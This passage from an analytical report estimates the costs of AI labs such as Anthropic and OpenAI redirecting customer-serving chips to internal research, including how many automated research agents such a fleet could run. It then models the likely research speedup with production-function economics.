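Stopping sales would also end the payments Anthropic makes to cloud companies for selling its models. If these companies keep 20% to 40% of the revenue and handle 25% to 48% of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would save $0.8 billion to $3.3 billion a quarter. That would extend its runway by at most about half a quarter. Continuing those sales would extend it more, and Anthropic may be unable to redirect the chips used for them anyway.

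A shutdown would also put at risk the further $20 billion that Google has offered Anthropic, which depends on revenue targets. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google has already bought about $10 billion of shares, and Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June. Losing the $20 billion would therefore not reduce the $131.7 billion. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on computing capacity instead of revenue, so Anthropic might still receive it.

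The share sale could bring in much more. Anthropic's November announcement (2026) offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) reports that the company also planned a separate, conditional placement of $26 billion.

### Why the commitment totals differ

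Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. They come from different versions of the filing and count different things.

| Total | Version of the filing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases only (Kahn) |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimate for capacity arriving in 2028–2031 (Forlini) |
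| $750 billion | Earlier draft | Cloud purchases, chip leases and up to $150 billion still under negotiation (Parekh) |
| About $800 billion | 26 October | A sum across suppliers, including $161 billion of leases for Google's chips through Broadcom (Parekh) |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including recent deals and leases that have not started (EconoTimes) |
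| $900.9 billion | 10 November | An update of the previous total (EconoTimes) |

Even the largest total leaves out contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, enough to bring that total to more than $1 trillion. Without the cancellable and conditional deals, the 2 November total falls to about $680 billion.

These totals say little about a redirection lasting a few months. About half of the $900.9 billion falls after 2030.

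### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI would give up less revenue than Anthropic and probably gain more chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August 2026, or about $10 billion a quarter. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. That is more than its customers pay, so OpenAI has to cover the difference from other sources even while it serves them.

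OpenAI has no public filing like Anthropic's, and Parekh doesn't expect its share sale until 2027, so there is no reliable figure for its cash. As a rule of thumb, every $50 billion it holds would pay for a year of compute at the 2026 rate. Its compute spending has been tripling each year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If it tripled again, the same money would last four months. OpenAI has also promised to buy about $750 billion of compute in future, by Parekh's September count.

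Google can afford a redirection more easily because most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, not Gemini. Alphabet could fund DeepMind's research for years without any Gemini subscribers, and it would also keep collecting Anthropic's minimum payments. But Gemini also writes answers in Google's search engine, and withdrawing them could send people to a competitor and hurt the advertising business. Google would therefore more likely spare search and take chips from the separate Gemini app or from cloud customers whose contracts allowed it.

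### What a chip earns from customers

A lab that wants more research compute can reassign chips from serving customers, or it can keep serving them and spend the revenue on more chips. If serving still took 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, about $2.7 billion spent on serving brought in $17 billion. Cloud companies may keep some of that revenue. After subtracting their share, Anthropic would still do better to rent extra chips unless they cost more than five or six times what it usually pays. If serving took 40% of spending, the threshold would be at least three and a half times the usual price.

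Even the expensive short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter apparently cost far less than that. So redirecting chips from customers to research makes financial sense for Anthropic only if it cannot get enough chips in time at any reasonable price. OpenAI's threshold is much lower. If half of its $50 billion compute budget serves customers, that $25 billion brings in about $40 billion in revenue, or $1.60 per dollar of compute.

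These are averages, but a lab would first drop the use that earns least per chip and give those chips to the best experiment waiting in the queue. As it moved more chips, it would have to turn away higher-paying customers to run less promising experiments. Cutting off all customers makes sense only if even the least useful research job is worth more per chip than the best-paying customer.

The value of faster research is much harder to estimate than the lost revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that a full redirection made Anthropic's research 20% faster. After six months, the company would be 1.2 months ahead of where it would have been, and it would have lost about $34 billion in revenue at the third quarter's pace. Each month gained would have cost $28 billion, or 2% of the top valuation in the share sale, which is $1.4 trillion according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to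 $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). The switch would pay off if being a month ahead raised the company's value by more than $28 billion and all its customers came back.

Anthropic may well think a month is worth that much. In its amended filing, it warns investors that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic is betting on AI that improves AI and expects to lose to its rivals if the bet fails. On that view, quarterly revenue matters much less than reaching the threshold first.

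### Rivals, customers and shareholders

If Anthropic stopped serving customers and its rivals did not, much of its $17 billion in quarterly revenue would go to them, and they could spend it on chips. If all the companies stopped together, none would lose customers to a rival or gain much of a lead. Any company that kept serving customers while the others stopped could raise its prices sharply, so each has a reason to let the others stop first. A lead of a month or two is worth most when the race is close, which is also when rivals are best placed to take the customers of a company that stops.

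Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors. He also said that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. That leaves some room for a bad year, but it isn't a plan for a year with no revenue.

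Some customers would not return. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. When a customer leaves, the lab loses that kind of growth as well as current revenue. A much better model would bring back many of the customers who can switch easily. But a business that had lost its AI system overnight would probably keep a second supplier from then on.

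Shareholders have limited power to stop a redirection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Directors could defend a temporary loss of revenue as serving the company's purpose or as an investment.

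A lab would have more trouble if it had planned to stop serving customers while it was selling shares. Investors who had bought into a growing business could sue, arguing that the company had misled them. Anthropic also needs investors' confidence to raise more money, and that confidence can change quickly. Nolan notes that some people had suggested a valuation of $2 trillion only weeks before the company set its price range.

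### Quieter ways to move chips

A lab can free many of its serving chips without shutting down its service. Tightening usage limits is the fastest way, and the lab can start with the customers who pay the least for the compute they use.

Raising prices could free chips with little loss of revenue. If a company raised its prices by 25% and customers cut their use by 20%, revenue would stay the same and a fifth of the serving chips would become available. For Anthropic, that would raise R&D compute by about 7%. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it could apply the increase to most of its business. But competition limits how much it can raise prices. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million.

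Ending free service would cost a lab little revenue at first, although some free users would later have become paying customers. OpenAI would probably free up more computing capacity this way than Anthropic would, because ChatGPT has so many free users.

A lab could also keep its strongest model for its own researchers and sell an older or smaller one. This would save the chips that customers would have used to run the new model, and rivals could not study it. But customers compare models, so the lab could lose sales. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to models that compared poorly with rivals' in practical use.

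The biggest of these quiet moves is to give all newly delivered chips to research. Existing customers keep their service, but the company stops adding capacity for new demand. The table shows the units available for R&D under each plan, assuming a fleet that starts at 100 units, with 27 serving customers, and grows fourfold in a year at a steady rate. It leaves out limits on moving hosted chips.

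| Time | Normal plan | All new chips to research | Sudden switch of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73 | 73 | 100 |
| After 6 months | 146 | 173 | 200 |
| After 12 months | 292 | 373 | 400 |

By the end of the year, diverting new chips gives research 28% more compute than the normal plan, compared with 37% for the sudden switch. Over the whole year, it provides a little over half as much extra compute as the switch. At OpenAI, with half of its compute serving customers and total compute tripling over the year, the year-end gain would be 67% from diverting new chips and 100% from the switch.

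Holding the serving fleet constant would still cost Anthropic revenue. If revenue normally grew in step with the fleet, Anthropic would earn about $147 billion over the year with normal growth, but only $68 billion with a constant fleet. The loss of about $79 billion is a little over half of what a shutdown would cost. In this simple model, the revenue lost per diverted chip is the same as in a shutdown. In practice it should be lower, because a company short of capacity can raise prices and keep its best customers, and it can resume adding serving chips whenever it likes.

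The diversion would also use much less cash than a shutdown. Anthropic would still take in $68 billion over the year, leaving it about $21 billion short of its signed compute bills and other costs, compared with $89 billion in a shutdown. Its June cash would last about two and a half years, roughly twice as long as with no revenue. But research would gain compute slowly. After three months, it would have only 11% more than under the normal plan, which is little help to a lab that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks.

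## How many automated researchers could a redirected fleet run?

With the models and software of 2026, the chips that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025 could run between 200,000 and several million research agents at once. The count depends on the size of the model, how much text each agent keeps in memory and how fast it works. For a leading lab's best model, the evidence suggests a few hundred thousand. The agents would add much less research labour than the same number of people, because they need supervision, repeat one another's work and fail at some tasks however many copies try.

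### The formula

The number of agents that can run at once is

*N* = *C* × *T* / *s*

where *C* is the number of chips, *T* is the number of tokens per second that each chip can handle, and *s* is the number of tokens per second that each agent uses, averaged over its working time and its pauses.

*T* and *s* have to count the same tokens. With every request, a coding agent sends the model its session history, most of which the chips can read from a cache instead of processing again. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed real coding sessions from their own firm, SemiAnalysis, on many kinds of chip. With one large model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes another benchmark, which counts input, cached input and output together as throughput. Dividing that combined throughput by an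 agent's output alone would greatly overestimate the number of agents.

Public figures for total tokens allow a rough estimate. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, an OpenAI engineer ran 100 copies of Codex, the company's coding agent, for 30 days and used 603 billion tokens, or about 2,300 per second per agent. One set-up in the AgentX tests handled 53,004 tokens per second per chip, enough for about 23 such agents on each chip.

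Quilici and colleagues also report how many sessions a server carried at once, which gives *T*/*s* directly. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips carried 196 sessions, or 24.5 per chip, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights. That is close to the 23 calculated earlier, but the match is partly luck because the two calculations involve different models.

OpenAI's serving fleet was equivalent to about 870,000 H100e. If it had the same mix of chips as the rest of the company's fleet, and each Blackwell (the generation that includes the B200) counted as 2.53 H100e, it contained about 216,000 Blackwells and 324,000 older Hoppers. At 24.5 sessions per chip, the Blackwells alone could run 5.3 million agents. The Hoppers would add fewer agents per chip because they have too little memory to run many of these sessions efficiently.

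### Memory, model size and speed

The B200 server had room in its chips' main memory for about 22 million tokens of cached history, or 112,000 per session. If every agent needed a million tokens, only 22 agents would fit, about a ninth as many. The server can move some caches to its ordinary memory, but fetching them back takes time.

A server with B300 chips, which have 50% more memory than B200s, had room to cache 43 million tokens and handled 384 sessions. The cache space nearly doubled because the weights take up a fixed amount of memory, about half of the B200 server's total by these figures. A bigger model leaves less room for caches. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit on an eight-chip B200 server. Quilici and colleagues use it as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they estimate are in the same size range.

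Small models can run much faster than large ones. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets target speeds based on the services providers sell. The targets range from 20 to 180 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 100 to 2,000 for gpt-oss-120b, which has less than a tenth as many weights. A lab could probably run ten times as many agents on a model that small, but they would be much weaker researchers.

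The benchmark adds agents to a system until the system can no longer give each one the target speed. If total output stayed constant, lowering the target from 180 to 20 tokens per second would allow nine times as many agents. The real gain should be larger, because bigger batches raise total output. Customers pay extra for speed. Steinberger's $1.3 million bill for the month would have been about $300,000 without the faster service.

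Agents that rarely pause also use more capacity. Steinberger's agents each sent a request every 34 seconds on average. If each request produced 413 tokens, an agent's output averaged 12 tokens per second. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours, which works out to 41 tokens per second per agent.

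The cost of that run gives a rough estimate of how much compute an agent running OpenAI's best model uses. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If that means $2 million to $9 million, each agent cost $2.30 to $10.20 an hour, which at $2 per H100e-hour is the equivalent of one to five H100s. The true number is lower if the executives were using API prices, which include a profit, and higher if many of the agents ran for only part of the 88 hours.

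| Model and way of working | Agents the fleet could run at once |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 112,000 tokens of history each | 5.3 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million tokens of history each | 600,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 41 output tokens per second each | 1.6 million |
| OpenAI's internal model, as used on Navier–Stokes | 170,000–770,000 |

The DeepSeek rows count only the Blackwell chips, and the last row counts all 870,000 H100e. A lab that redirected its fleet would want its best model on most research tasks, so the last row is the best guide. Monitoring at OpenAI's current rate would lower all these counts by about a sixth.

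These counts will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100e could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Part of that gain came from newer chips, so a fleet of older chips would gain only from better software.

### A check in money

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 a day of inference for coding agents, valued at the API list prices that developers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $184 million a day. Inference worth that much at list prices would supply about 307,000 people at $600 a day, or 26,000 at $7,000.

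This comparison applies one company's usage to another company's revenue, and the two companies' models and prices differ. It also assumes that Anthropic's customers pay list prices. If they paid 30% less on average, the same chips could supply about 439,000 people at the median rate. Subscribers who use their full allowance may pay much less than that per token. However, these totals include Anthropic's hosted chips, which it may be unable to redirect.

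OpenAI's figures also imply a price for an hour of agent time. If half of the researchers use more than $600 a day, and a tenth use more than $7,000, the average is above $940. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time. If the two figures cover the same usage, an hour costs more than $38 at list prices. At that price, before any discounts, Anthropic's revenue would pay for at most about 200,000 agents running day and night. This is fairly close to the estimate from the Navier–Stokes run, since Anthropic's serving fleet in the third quarter was probably similar in size to OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

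### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's researchers quickly came to rely on agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median active user in its research department generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The heaviest 1% of users across the company regularly ran many agents at once, for a total of more than 60 agent-hours in a day. Total agent time in the research organisation was below total human working time until June, but was 3.1 times as high by mid-August.

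Epoch AI estimates that researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Six more doublings would multiply it by 64, so OpenAI could not sustain that growth for long without taking chips from other uses.

The ratio of 3.1 measures how long agents run. OpenAI did not measure their output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as a full workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless describes the ratio as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

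OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed. It grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them and used an AI agent to judge the results. Success rates generally rose in several groups from January to July. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which could overstate the success rates if many of those tasks failed.

Longer tasks still needed a lot of human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure covers only successes, so it does not show how much time people spent on tasks that failed despite their help.

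In January, researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work. OpenAI says it has an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A fleet redirected in late 2026 would therefore mostly run intern-level agents, unless a lab had much better models that it hadn't released.

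### Why a copy is not a researcher

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, considers thousands or millions of copies of a system as good as a top human scientist. He says that fewer than 100 people may be driving today's biggest innovations. The fleets described here could run that many copies, but no lab has shown that its agents can choose research directions as well as those people do.

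Supervision alone could take up most of a lab's staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300,000 agents each finish a task every two hours, and that half of the tasks need five minutes of a person's time. Those 75,000 tasks an hour would keep 6,250 people busy around the clock. A lab could have agents supervise other agents, but the supervising agents may miss the same mistakes as the ones they check, especially if they run on the same model.

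Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. If *n* agents each choose at random from *m* equally likely ideas, the expected number of different ideas they try is

*m* × (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*n*)

If 1,000 agents each picked one of 1,000 equally likely ideas at random, they would try about 632 different ideas. Ten times as many agents would try practically all 1,000, which is only 58% more. Real agents probably overlap more, because a model is much more likely to generate some ideas than others. Repeating an idea can still help, since one agent may succeed where another made a mistake, but it adds less than trying a new one.

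OpenAI had to counter this problem in its work on Navier–Stokes. It gave separate groups different versions of the question and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. OpenAI had also moved agents over from other problems after a much smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related question in about 50 hours. People decided where to put the extra agents.

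Extra copies help least with tasks that the model cannot do at all. If an agent fails at random one time in five, a second attempt will often fix the problem, but a thousand copies may all fail in the same way if the model lacks the understanding a task requires. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

The number of copies can also understate how much labour they supply. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, about four times a standard working week, and it can write some programs in minutes that would take a person hours. On well-defined coding work, one copy may well get more done than one engineer.

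### Long reasoning on chosen problems

A lab could also use the fleet to reason at length about a list of hard problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that an internal model had solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 mathematics problems the company had tried it on, or about one in eleven. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

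Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking compute". OpenAI has not said how many chips this used. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

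If the failed attempts used as much as the successful ones, the whole run took 4 billion to 80 billion tokens and cost $400,000 to $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with progress. Even 80 billion tokens is well below the 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes alone. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the average result needed a fraction of the compute used for that problem.

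Some results cost even less. In August, OpenAI found new results on ten problems using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total at API rates, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That sum excludes the cost of turning the arguments into papers and formal proofs.

A redirected fleet could repeat the October run of 4,000 problems within three hours. In that time, 300,000 agents at 41 tokens per second each would generate about 133 billion tokens, and the problems would take between 3% and 60% of that. The same fleet could run 30 efforts the size of the Navier–Stokes one at once. A lab with that much capacity might well be limited by its supply of good problems before its supply of chips.

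A company could not usefully put its whole fleet behind one chain of reasoning. A single agent writing 41 tokens per second would need about 100 years to produce the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced in 88 hours. OpenAI avoided this limit by running many chains in parallel and letting agents exchange findings, in 2.7 million messages.

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A computer can also check answers to some AI research problems, such as making a program faster without changing its output. But testing a new training method usually requires training a model, which takes chips away from reasoning.

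## How much would research speed up at first?

A fleet full of agents can speed up research only as far as the company can test their ideas. Economists describe limits like this with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amount of each input. For AI research, the output, *Y*, is progress per month. The inputs are research labour, *L*, which comes from people and agents, and experiment compute, *K*. A common formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

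*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y*, *K* and *L* all equal 1 before the switch, so *Y* = 2 means research runs at twice its old pace. The weight *a* is how much experiment compute matters relative to labour. Output is a kind of average of the two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is low, the average stays close to the scarcer input. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

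Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the company gives all the freed chips to agents, which multiplies labour by 5 and leaves experiment compute unchanged. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research runs at 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or 1.67, times its old pace. If the elasticity is 1, the multiple is √5, or 2.24, and if it is 2, the multiple is (0.5 + 0.5 × √5)², or 2.62.

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can raise output above twice the old pace, because the labour term shrinks towards zero and leaves 1/0.5. At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no limit. The elasticity therefore matters far more for a very large increase in labour than for a fivefold one. With 100 times the labour, output would be 1.98, 10 or 30 times the old pace at the same three elasticities.

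### Agents or experiments?

A company could also give some of the freed chips to experiments. Suppose that out of every 80 chips, 40 serve customers, 10 run agents and 30 run experiments, and that agents do all the research labour. Moving the 40 serving chips to agents could multiply labour by 5, and moving them to experiments instead could multiply experiment compute by 2.33. Splitting them would increase both by smaller amounts.

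| Elasticity | Output if all go to agents | Output if all go to experiments | Best share for agents | Output at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 48% | 2.14 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.53 | 75% | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.60 | 100% | 2.62 |

With equal weights, the best ratio of experiment chips to agent chips is 3^(1 − σ), where 3 is the ratio before the switch and σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, the company would do best to also move 10 of its old experiment chips to agents, but that would raise output only to 2.67.

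The elasticity matters much less if experiments get some of the freed chips. If all of them go to agents, output could range from unchanged to 2.62 times the old pace, but with the best split it would at least double. A company that doesn't know its elasticity could divide the freed chips between agents and experiments in the old ratio. This would double both inputs, and therefore output, whatever the elasticity. If instead 27% of a company's compute serves customers, as at Anthropic in early 2026, the same division would raise output to 1.37 times the old pace.

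This calculation's weak point is its assumption that agents do all the labour. Staff do some of it too, and a company can't double its staff overnight as it can its agents.

### How much does extra labour count for?

Equal weights are convenient but probably overstate labour's contribution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the weights from spending. If a company buys its inputs in the cheapest mix, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%.

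*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies this to AI companies. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending and use 67%, which leaves labour a weight of about a third. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending in US data. Most of that research needs far less computing than AI research, so a third is the better guide for an AI company.

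If labour has a weight of a third, multiplying it by 5 multiplies output by 1.36 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, by 1.71 at 1 and by 1.99 at 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, adding more labour can raise output to at most 1.5 times its starting level, compared with 2 times when labour's weight is a half. With a weight of 0.7 and an elasticity of 1, the same fivefold increase in labour would more than triple output.

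A Google DeepMind researcher's guess also suggests that compute has the larger weight. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes the researcher, who works on the Gemini team, as thinking the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". At an elasticity of 1, that implies a weight of 0.70 for compute, close to Ho and Whitfill's figure. At an elasticity of 0.5, it implies a weight of 0.89, and even unlimited labour would raise output by only 12.5%. This is one person's offhand remark, and the compute figure may cover final training runs as well as experiments.

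The labour also has a bottleneck, because agents cannot yet do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, GovAI, 2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do, and uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks.

Suppose that agents can do half of the tasks and already supply as much labour as the staff. In Tadepalli's model, people and agents together then do twice as much as the staff could do alone. With five times as many agents, they do 3.7 times as much as the staff alone, which is only 1.83 times as much as before, because the tasks that need people don't speed up as much. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, but the first formula includes it. If labour increases 1.83 times, with equal weights and no extra experiments, that formula gives 1.29 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.38 times at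 2. So five times as many agents could mean only 30% to 40% more research.

Agents' share of research spending gives another rough check. If they take 10% of it (an invented figure), five times as many agents would raise output by 17% at an elasticity of 1. But spending shares are a good guide only once a company has settled on a mix of inputs, and AI companies clearly haven't. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started below 1%. Growth that fast suggests that OpenAI had too few agents for most of that time, in which case its past spending would understate the value of adding more.

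### Two opposite estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and for each one estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of compute and the amount of research compute.

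The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If it can't replace them, compute per employee will hardly change. The elasticity is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in relative price.

In the first version, the input is raw compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over these years, and the companies bought so much of it that labour's share of spending fell, as one would expect if compute and labour replace each other easily.

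The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu divide a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training, which gives the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Labour's share of spending still fell, as it would if companies could not replace these experiments with more researchers. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

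If a company multiplies its labour by 5, the first estimate implies 2.7 times the output with equal weights, while the second implies no increase.

The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the second estimate can reflect only changes in staff numbers. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The assumption also fits poorly with the earlier figure, which Cunningham and colleagues credit to Josh You, that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. However, Josh You may define training differently from Whitfill and Wu.

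The first version has better data but fails a test that Whitfill and Wu propose. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers also include people outside research, and much of their pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

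### How tight is the compute limit?

The argument for a tight limit is that AI research is largely trial and error. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works without training a model, and better planning can replace only some of those runs. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor for progress", and some other bottlenecks are already shrinking. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance dropped in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them.

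Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute limits research speed less than figures from other industries suggest. If the elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing applied to AI research, with equal weights on the two inputs, even unlimited superhuman researchers could make AI software improve only about six times faster. Forethought finds any ceiling below ten times implausible, because such researchers could design much better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the failures early, while a washing machine factory has few comparable options.

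Forethought also points out that the economic studies cover small changes, typically a doubling of labour relative to capital, and count only extra workers, not smarter or faster ones. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Researcher quality matters less for a redirected fleet, which runs more copies of the models a company already has. It could still matter if the company had a much better model that previously took too much compute to run widely.

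Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking agents could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic for the agents of 2026, which still need people to set priorities, but reorganisation is a good reason to expect the gain to grow during the first months of a redirection.

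The sharpest disagreement is about frontier-sized experiments. If only large runs reveal which ideas work, running more small experiments won't help much. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, says a key question is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which extra researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments, but weaker evidence against a value like 0.5.

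Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The table compares the values in this debate, with equal weights and unchanged experiment compute.

| Elasticity | Basis | Output with 5 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments (rounded up) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.61 | Tadepalli's baseline | 1.8 | 3 |
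| About 0.7 | US manufacturing | 2.0 | 6 |
| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's guess | 2.1 | 32 |
| 1 | High end of Forethought's guess | 2.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.7 | No limit |

Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, not from a new measurement. The range around it, from 0 to 0.83, reflects how little is known about the true value. Elasticities from 0.61 to 1 give very different ceilings but similar initial speedups, between 1.8 and 2.2 times. For a company about to redirect its fleet, the weight given to labour and the tasks agents cannot do therefore matter at least as much as the elasticity.

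An experiment could settle much of this. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to produce data from a similar experiment. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested using agents instead of human researchers to lower the cost.

The easiest of their suggestions is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might not be precise enough to estimate the elasticity. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers alone would raise output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2, and few managers could tell these apart. The differences would be larger with ten or a hundred times as many researchers, but no manager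 has experienced such an increase.

### The penalty for working in parallel

Even with enough compute for everyone, a sudden increase in research effort would increase progress less than proportionally, because teams duplicate one another's work and some discoveries have to come before others. Economists represent this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. Multiplying effort by *Y* then multiplies progress by *Y*^λ instead of *Y*.

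Whitfill and Wu include λ in their model, as does Tadepalli, but neither paper estimates it separately. If a redirection doubled research effort, progress would be 1.68 times as fast with a λ of 0.75 and 1.41 times as fast with a λ of 0.5. In the earlier example, where agents picked ideas at random from a fixed list, ten times as many agents tried 58% more ideas, which corresponds to a λ of only 0.2 for labour. λ should be higher in real research, because agents can coordinate and finished work suggests new ideas.

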